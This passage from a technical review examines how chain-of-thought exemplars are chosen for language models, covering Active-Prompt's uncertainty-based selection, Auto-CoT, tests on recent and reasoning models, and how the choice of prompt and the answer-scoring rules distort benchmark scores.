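They also found that discarding long chains altogether often did worse than plain voting. When they tried the three-shortest rule themselves, it did better than plain voting on one model and worse on another.

Parascandolo and colleagues list several possible reasons why long chains are now a bad sign. A model may get stuck and repeat itself, mistakes may accumulate, and some reinforcement learning methods penalise a wrong answer less if it is long. They measure length in tokens, not steps, so their results are only loosely comparable with those of Fu and colleagues. None of this tests whether long exemplars in the prompt still help.

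### Active prompting

Complexity-based prompting ignores what the model finds difficult. Diao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Active Prompting with Chain-of-Thought for Large Language Models*, borrow an idea from active learning, in which people label the examples that a model is least sure about. Their method, Active-Prompt, has four stages:

1. The model answers each question in a pool of up to 1,000 training questions ten times, with some randomness. The pool needs no answers.
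2. A program ranks the questions by how uncertain the model seems.
3. A person writes rationales and answers for the top few, usually eight.
4. These exemplars go in front of every test question. In the main experiments the model then answers 40 times and takes a vote.

The main measures of uncertainty are disagreement and entropy. If $k$ samples contain $h$ distinct answers, disagreement is $u = h/k$. Entropy also takes account of how often each answer occurs. If $p_j$ is the share of samples that give answer $j$, then

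$$H = -\sum_{j=1}^{h} p_j \ln p_j.$$

Suppose that the ten answers to one question split 6-2-1-1 and the ten answers to another split 7-1-1-1. Each question has four distinct answers, so disagreement is 0.4 for both. The entropies are

$$-(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 + 2 \times 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 1.09$$

$$-(0.7 \ln 0.7 + 3 \times 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.94$$

Entropy therefore ranks the 6-2-1-1 question as more uncertain. The difference matters most for yes-or-no questions, where disagreement is the same for a 5-5 split and a 9-1 split, so Diao and colleagues had to take answer frequencies into account on StrategyQA.

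They also tried asking the model how confident it was, which worked badly. One question was how many years a tyre will last if it can turn 10,440,000 times and turns 145,000 times a month. The answer is 72 months, or six years. The model divided the wrong way round, answered 0.0139 years and rated itself very confident.

The questions that Active-Prompt selects for GSM8K tend to be long. In one, a freelancer has $4,000 and is waiting for payments from three clients. The first will pay half that amount, the second two-fifths more than the first, and the third twice as much as the other two together. The rationale calculates each payment in turn and arrives at a total of $18,400.

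Such exemplars average 160 words, so Diao and colleagues checked whether length alone explained the results. They expanded the rationales in the handwritten set until they averaged 155 words. On gpt-3.5-turbo, GSM8K accuracy fell from 74.2% to 69.4%, while Active-Prompt scored 77.1%. Lengthening the solutions to easy questions is evidently less effective than choosing harder questions.

### How much the selection adds

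The fairest test in the paper compares Active-Prompt with random questions from the same training data, with the same person writing the rationales for both. On GSM8K with Codex and 40-sample voting, random questions scored 78.6%, the questions with the most disagreement scored 82.2%, and selecting by entropy scored 83.4%. The random questions barely beat the old handwritten exemplars (78.0%), so the gain seems to come from the selection rather than the annotator's skill.

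Selection by disagreement helped most on GSM8K. On the other seven benchmarks, it beat random selection by 0.5 to 2.0 points. Results also depend on who writes the rationales. When Diao and colleagues used GSM8K's own solutions as the rationales for the selected questions, the score rose from 82.2% to 84.0%, a gain about half as large as the one from selection.

The comparison between Active-Prompt and Auto-CoT is misleading. In the main results for text-davinci-002 on GSM8K, Active-Prompt scores 73.2% and Auto-CoT 47.9%. The Active-Prompt score uses a vote over 40 samples, while the Auto-CoT score, which comes from Zhang and colleagues, uses a single answer. Voting alone raises the score with handwritten exemplars from 46.9% to 58.2%. Codex, a stronger model, also picked the questions for Active-Prompt. When text-davinci-002 picked its own questions and gave one answer to each test question,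 it scored 48.4%, half a point above Auto-CoT.

An appendix has a better comparison, which uses Codex without voting. Active-Prompt beat Auto-CoT by 4.2 points on GSM8K (67.0% to 62.8%), 2.3 on MultiArith and 1.3 on AddSub. But a person wrote the rationales for Active-Prompt, while the model wrote them for Auto-CoT, so the lead could come from better questions, better rationales or both. With gpt-3.5-turbo, Active-Prompt beat complexity-based prompting on GSM8K by only 0.8 points (77.1% to 76.3%).

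Diao and colleagues also tested whether questions selected by one model work for another:

| Model that answers | Handwritten exemplars (%) | Own selection (%) | Another model's selection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 61.7 | 67.2 | 65.6 (Codex) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 74.2 | 77.1 | 78.7 (Llama-2-70b-chat) |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 54.8 | 56.9 | 58.9 (gpt-3.5-turbo) |

These are GSM8K scores without voting. Borrowed questions worked about as well as a model's own, which is useful because a free model can do the 10,000 runs of the first stage. Diao and colleagues infer that the uncertainty comes from the task and not from the model. The test doesn't quite show that, because it has no comparison with random questions annotated by the same person, and any well-written GSM8K examples might transfer. The smaller differences are also doubtful, because the paper elsewhere gives different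 scores for Llama-2 with its own selection, 57.7% instead of 56.9% on GSM8K and 86.8% instead of 83.2% on SingleEq.

### Simple questions or hard ones?

Auto-CoT's limits of 60 tokens per question and five steps per rationale would exclude both the freelancer question and Fu and colleagues' nine-step exemplars. Much of this apparent conflict arises because Auto-CoT has a model write its rationales, while the other two methods use rationales written by people.

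Zhang and colleagues set those limits to keep the model's own mistakes out of the exemplars. On AddSub, the limits and the answer check cut the average number of wrong exemplars from 5 to 1.7 out of 8. Reasoning written by a person who can solve the hard questions doesn't need these safeguards.

The clearest support comes from *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Self-Adaptive Prompting* (Wan, Sun and colleagues, 2023). Its method has the model write its own rationales, then selects questions with low entropy, where Active-Prompt selects those with high entropy, because consistent answers are more often correct. It keeps only rationales that lead to the majority answer, and penalises repetitive rationales and exemplars that resemble each other. On GSM8K with Google's PaLM-62B, this scored 30.2%, level with five handwritten exemplars (30.3%). Auto-CoT scored 9.2%, below the 20.9% that the model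 reached with no exemplars. All four scores use voting over 14 samples.

With the much larger PaLM-540B, Auto-CoT almost caught up (71.4% to 71.9%). Wan and colleagues conclude that wrong exemplars do little harm to large models on easy tasks, as Zhang and colleagues had found, but often harm smaller models or those facing harder tasks. Low entropy does not guarantee correctness. On an early version of Codex that could solve few GSM8K problems, Wan and colleagues' method scored 8.7%, compared with 10.2% without exemplars.

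It probably matters whether the rationales are correct, but not whether a person wrote them. Shao and colleagues used model-written rationales, removed most of the mistakes with a vote, and still did best with the longest ones. In Fu and colleagues' comparison, people had written the rationales for both typical and complex questions, and the complex ones did better by 6.5 points on GSM8K.

But even with correct rationales, the hardest questions aren't always the best choice. In *Tailored Teaching with Balanced Difficulty*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested Active-Prompt on questions about images, using the rationales supplied with the datasets. Averaged over five benchmarks, it scored lower than random exemplars on Llama3.2-vision (52.8% against 58.4%) and Qwen2.5-VL (40.7% against 42.0%), and about the same on Llava. Most of the gap on Llama3.2-vision comes from one benchmark, ScienceQA,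 where Active-Prompt trailed by 20 points.

Yang and colleagues did better by mixing easy and hard questions. They split the questions into two halves by disagreement, scored each question's complexity with a separate model, and took equal numbers of high- and low-complexity questions from each half. This mix beat random exemplars by 1.2 to 2.4 points on average, and also beat selections of only hard or only easy questions. The models were small (7 to 11 billion parameters), and many of the questions depend more on reading an image than on a long calculation, so the result may not carry over to arithmetic.

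## The view that exemplars mainly show format, and tests on recent models

Some researchers think exemplars mainly show a model that it should write out steps, what the steps should look like and how to state the answer. In their view, the model can already reason and learns little from an exemplar's logic. If they are right, choosing exemplars carefully can only help a model that would otherwise answer in the wrong form.

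### Rationales with bad logic

Two early studies tested exemplars with invalid rationales. *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2022) kept the questions and answers of ordinary exemplars but rewrote the steps so that they no longer followed from each other. For the tennis-ball problem, such a rationale might be "Roger started with 5 balls, which is 5 − 3 = 2 more than a can holds. 2 + 9 = 11." Prompts like this kept 80 to 90% of the performance of valid ones. Whether the steps were relevant to the question and in a sensible order mattered more than whether they were valid. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) found that invalid rationales raised scores on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks, about as much as valid ones.

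In Zhang and colleagues' test for Auto-CoT, shuffling the rationales or answers cut accuracy sharply. This seems to contradict the result for invalid rationales, but those were still about the right question and led to the right answer. A shuffled rationale is about some other problem and usually ends in a number that doesn't match the answer below it. Models of that period apparently tolerated bad steps, but not a rationale that had nothing to do with its question or answer.

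The model scored half as well with shuffled answers as with no rationales (17.0% against 33.8%). Presumably it copied the pattern and gave answers unrelated to its working, as one would expect if exemplars mainly show format.

Format can't fully explain why exemplars help those models, though, unless "format" includes the number of steps. Fu and colleagues' complex exemplars outperformed random ones from the same dataset, even though both sets had the same layout.

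### Eight exemplars or none

In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether exemplars still help newer models with mathematics. They used instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mainly from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. The benchmarks were GSM8K and MATH, a set of 5,000 high-school competition problems. In every prompt, they instructed the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a LaTeX box.

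Cheng and colleagues first found a fault in how GSM8K answers are scored. Common evaluation programs, such as OpenCompass, take the last number in the output as the answer, which often misjudges a model that has put its answer in a box as instructed. Exemplars hide the problem because the model copies their closing phrase, "So the answer is". Few-shot CoT beat zero-shot CoT under this rule, but zero-shot CoT did better when the researchers scored the number in the box instead.

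That first comparison is uneven because only the zero-shot scores were corrected, but it does show what the exemplars had been contributing. Under the old rule, exemplars still helped when "xxx" replaced the questions and rationales, leaving only the closing phrase. Without the phrase, accuracy fell back to the zero-shot level.

The later comparisons all use the corrected rule. Cheng and colleagues picked eight exemplars at random, by similarity, by complexity and by four other methods, some of which aim for variety. Most combinations of model and method did no better than zero-shot CoT, and many did worse. On GSM8K, complexity-based selection with four or six exemplars beat zero-shot CoT for two models, but only by about 0.2 points, or three questions. On MATH, nearly every selection method did worse than zero-shot CoT. They do not name Auto-CoT or active prompting among their methods.

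Older and weaker models, including Llama-2-7B, Qwen-7B and the very small Llama-3.2-1B, still did much better with exemplars, even with correct scoring. So these results don't contradict the gains reported in 2022 and 2023. Cheng and colleagues suggest that newer models were trained on so much step-by-step reasoning that they no longer need examples of it.

Better rationales helped a little. Exemplars written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen2.5-Max, generally beat the standard ones. In a few cases they also beat zero-shot CoT, for example when Qwen2.5-72B was given six exemplars from Qwen2.5-Max on MATH.

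Cheng and colleagues then damaged the exemplars by replacing half the words with "XXX" or by shuffling all the words. Accuracy hardly changed in most settings, and they conclude that strong models tend to ignore exemplars. But their error counts suggest that exemplars do have an effect. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B got 183 questions wrong without exemplars and 182 with eight, yet only 91 questions were wrong both times. The exemplars changed many answers, and the gains and losses cancelled out. A small change to the instruction might change which questions the model gets wrong just as much, so this doesn't show that the model used the reasoning in the exemplars.

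### Exemplars in the model's own style

The losses may occur because exemplars push a model away from its usual way of writing. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, tested this on GSM8K by comparing the dataset's human-written solutions with solutions that each model had written itself. They kept a model's solution only if its final answer was correct. Mathstral is trained for mathematics, and the other two models are general-purpose.

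| Prompt | Mathstral-7B (%) | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight human-written exemplars, best variant | 74.2 | 86.4 | 79.8 |
| Eight self-written exemplars | 83.3 | 89.4 | 75.8 |
| Eight self-written exemplars, produced with zero-shot CoT | 85.5 | 91.5 | 82.0 |
| Question alone | 83.8 | 88.6 | 67.3 |
| Zero-shot CoT | 86.1 | 90.9 | 81.4 |

Mathstral scored almost 10 points lower with human-written exemplars than with the question alone. Most of that loss disappeared with self-written exemplars, but zero-shot CoT was still slightly better. Qwen and Llama gained 0.6 points over zero-shot CoT from eight self-written exemplars, and Llama gained 3.0 points from sixteen.

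Pushkin and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. Exemplars guide a model towards step-by-step reasoning, but they also distract it by making it adapt to someone else's style and layout. As models improve, they need less guidance, but the distraction remains. Llama still needed some guidance, because when it got only the question, it sometimes stated an answer before doing any working. On a problem about mixing fruit drinks, it began with "16 liters", correctly worked out 15, and then reasoned its way back to a wrong answer.

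The exemplars were all chosen at random, so the experiment tests who should write them, not how to select them. It also doesn't isolate the effect of human authorship, because the dataset's solutions may differ from the models' in length and detail as well as style.

The paper overstates one result. The text says human-written exemplars got Qwen to at most 83.4%, five points below its score with the question alone. But the paper's results include 87.6% with four such exemplars, only one point below.

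That discrepancy comes from how the answers were read. Pushkin and colleagues either looked for a number after four hash signs, as in the dataset's solutions, or asked the model to restate its final answer as a single number. These are Qwen's scores with human-written exemplars and no instruction about the answer format:

| Number of exemplars | Hash-sign rule (%) | Model restates its answer (%) |
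|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 86.9 |
| 2 | 14.7 | 85.8 |
| 4 | 52.8 | 87.6 |
| 8 | 72.9 | 86.4 |
| 16 | 81.1 | 84.5 |

The two scores in each row are for the same solutions. The second column shows that the model could already solve the problems without exemplars and got slightly worse with more of them. Scores in the first column rise from very low to good with sixteen exemplars because the model learned from them where to put the hash signs.

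### Logic and time problems

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics, which developers train models on heavily. Exemplars seem to do more for logic problems. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, used ProverQA, in which a model has to draw conclusions from a list of stated facts. They also made a distracting version of each exemplar by adding irrelevant facts and reordering the rest, while keeping the rationale and answer correct. These are the results on the hardest problems:

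| Model | No exemplars (%) | Eight exemplars (%) | Eight distracting exemplars (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.0 | 57.8 | 51.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 58.3 | 75.0 | 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 59.3 | 75.2 | 71.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.3 | 71.5 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 82.0 | 87.1 | 86.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87.3 | 85.9 | 84.6 |

Qwen2.5-72B gained 16 points here, although Cheng and colleagues had found that exemplars did little for it in mathematics. The newest models were less consistent. Qwen3.5-27B gained five points, while Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-31B lost one or two. On the medium problems, all the models gained, but the strongest gained only one to three points.

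Qiu and colleagues report only one score without exemplars for each model, so their results can't separate the effect of the exemplars from the effect an instruction to reason would have had. In Pushkin and colleagues' test, the instruction alone raised Llama's score by 14 points.

The smallest Llama model did worse with the distracting exemplars than with none, even though the exemplars were correct. Larger and newer models were much less sensitive to them, which fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that damaged exemplars do little harm.

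*When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) tested seven models on civil time, the clock and calendar time in everyday use. The prompts contained two, four or eight exemplars of the same type of task as the question. A Llama model failed to produce usable output without exemplars, but got 36.8% of answers exactly right with two and 42.2% with eight. Much of that gain must come from learning the format. But in several settings many answers were in the right format and still wrong, so learning the format wasn't enough to solve the problems. The gains varied a lot between models, and more exemplars did not always help.

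### Models trained to reason

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought, often with checks and corrections, before they answer. Developers train them to do so, largely by rewarding correct final answers. The best-known open example is DeepSeek-R1. The paper that introduced it, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), reports that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades" the model's performance and recommends that users describe the problem and the output format without exemplars.

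Old exemplars may be too simple for such models, so Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, used rationales from DeepSeek-R1. For each test question, they retrieved the most similar problems from a collection of 114,000 and put them in the prompt with R1's reasoning. They tested three Qwen3 models and two "distilled" models, smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output.

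Every model did worse with exemplars. On AIME 2025, a competition for strong high-school students, one exemplar lowered accuracy by about 6 to 16% and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, one exemplar lowered accuracy by 1 to 5% and three by 4 to 8%. An unfamiliar style is an unlikely explanation, because the distilled models had trained on the same kind of reasoning.

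Wang and colleagues think that the models treat similar problems as identical and copy steps that don't apply. This resembles "misleading by similarity" in Auto-CoT, but here the rationales are of high quality. In one case, the exemplar was a problem in which no two people could sit in adjacent chairs. The new problem only required that nobody have neighbours on both sides, but the model applied the stricter rule.

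Another of their cases is less convincing. The problem is about numbers that use each of the digits 1 to 8 and are divisible by 22, and the model concluded that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions each add up to 18. This is correct, although Wang and colleagues present it as a mistake carried over from the exemplar. The digits total 36, and for divisibility by 11 the two sums must differ by 0 or 22. A difference of 22 would need four different digits that add up to 7, which is impossible.

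The experiment did not include random or varied exemplars, so it can't show whether similarity is to blame. Length may also be to blame, since the retrieved rationales for AIME averaged more than 6,000 tokens, and three of them put a lot of text before the question. The result is evidence against similarity retrieval with long rationales, but it is weak evidence about Auto-CoT's method of choosing varied questions.

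Their remedy, Insight-to-Solve, keeps the exemplar's reasoning away from the final solution:

1. The model compares the exemplar's question with the new one.
2. It reads the exemplar's rationale and lists the strategies that might carry over.
3. It solves the new question from that list, without the rationale in the prompt.

A longer version then has the model criticise and revise its reasoning. On AIME 2025, the 14-billion-parameter distilled model scored 50.0% with the question alone, 54.0% with the basic method and 60.0% with revision. GPT-4.1's score rose from 34.0% to 48.0% with the basic method.

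It's unclear how much of this comes from the exemplars, because the method also uses several times as much computation. With no exemplar, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 56.7% when it revised its own answer, more than with the basic method. A vote over 32 answers scored 62.0%, more than the full method. On GPQA, though, the full method beat the vote, 63.0% to 60.3%.

In *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about exemplars. They tested the distilled models on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The 32-billion-parameter model solved 3 problems (10.0%) with the question alone, 17 (56.7%) with one exemplar and 13 (43.3%) with five. They argue that reasoning models overthink and that an exemplar reduces this. Without exemplars, this model averaged 414 reflections, such as "Wait", per problem, and with five exemplars it averaged fewer than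 3.

The baseline is far too low. DeepSeek's own figure for this model on AIME 2024 is 72.6%, well above the best score with an exemplar. The baselines for the smaller models are also too low. Ge and colleagues report 6.7% for the 7-billion-parameter model with the question alone, while Wang and colleagues got 42.0% from it on AIME 2025.

The set-up probably explains the gap. Ge and colleagues used greedy decoding, which can make a model repeat itself, and labelled the text only "Question" and "Answer". Hundreds of reflections on one problem look more like a repetition loop than excessive caution. An exemplar may have helped by showing the model how to finish.

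One of their own results supports this reading. The distilled model based on Llama, which had a slightly different prompt, started from a much higher score of 36.7% on AIME 2024, and five exemplars lowered it to 23.3%.

### The effect on measured capabilities

Few-shot CoT with human-written exemplars is still a standard way to test new models. According to Pushkin and colleagues, the official reports on Mathstral and Qwen2.5 both used it. They warn that it makes models look weaker and new methods look better than they are. A method that got Mathstral to 84% on GSM8K would appear to add about 10 points to the few-shot score of 74.2%, but Mathstral already scores 83.8% when given only the question.

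The choice between exemplars and zero-shot CoT can also change which model scores higher. Llama leads Mathstral by 79.8% to 74.2% with eight human-written exemplars, but Mathstral leads by 86.1% to 81.4% with zero-shot CoT.

Pushkin and colleagues recommend giving advanced models the question alone, but any single default prompt will underrate some models. Using the question alone would understate Llama's accuracy on GSM8K by 14 points, and leaving out exemplars might also understate Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy on hard logic problems. An evaluation of what a model can do should try several prompts, including zero-shot CoT and exemplars in the model's own style, and choose between them using questions outside the test set. It should also check a sample of the answers by hand, since the rule for reading them changed one of Qwen's scores by 84 points.

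There is little evidence on today's strongest models. These experiments mostly used open-weight models with at most 72 billion parameters, and the only closed models tested, GPT-4.1 and o1-mini, are well behind the current best models.
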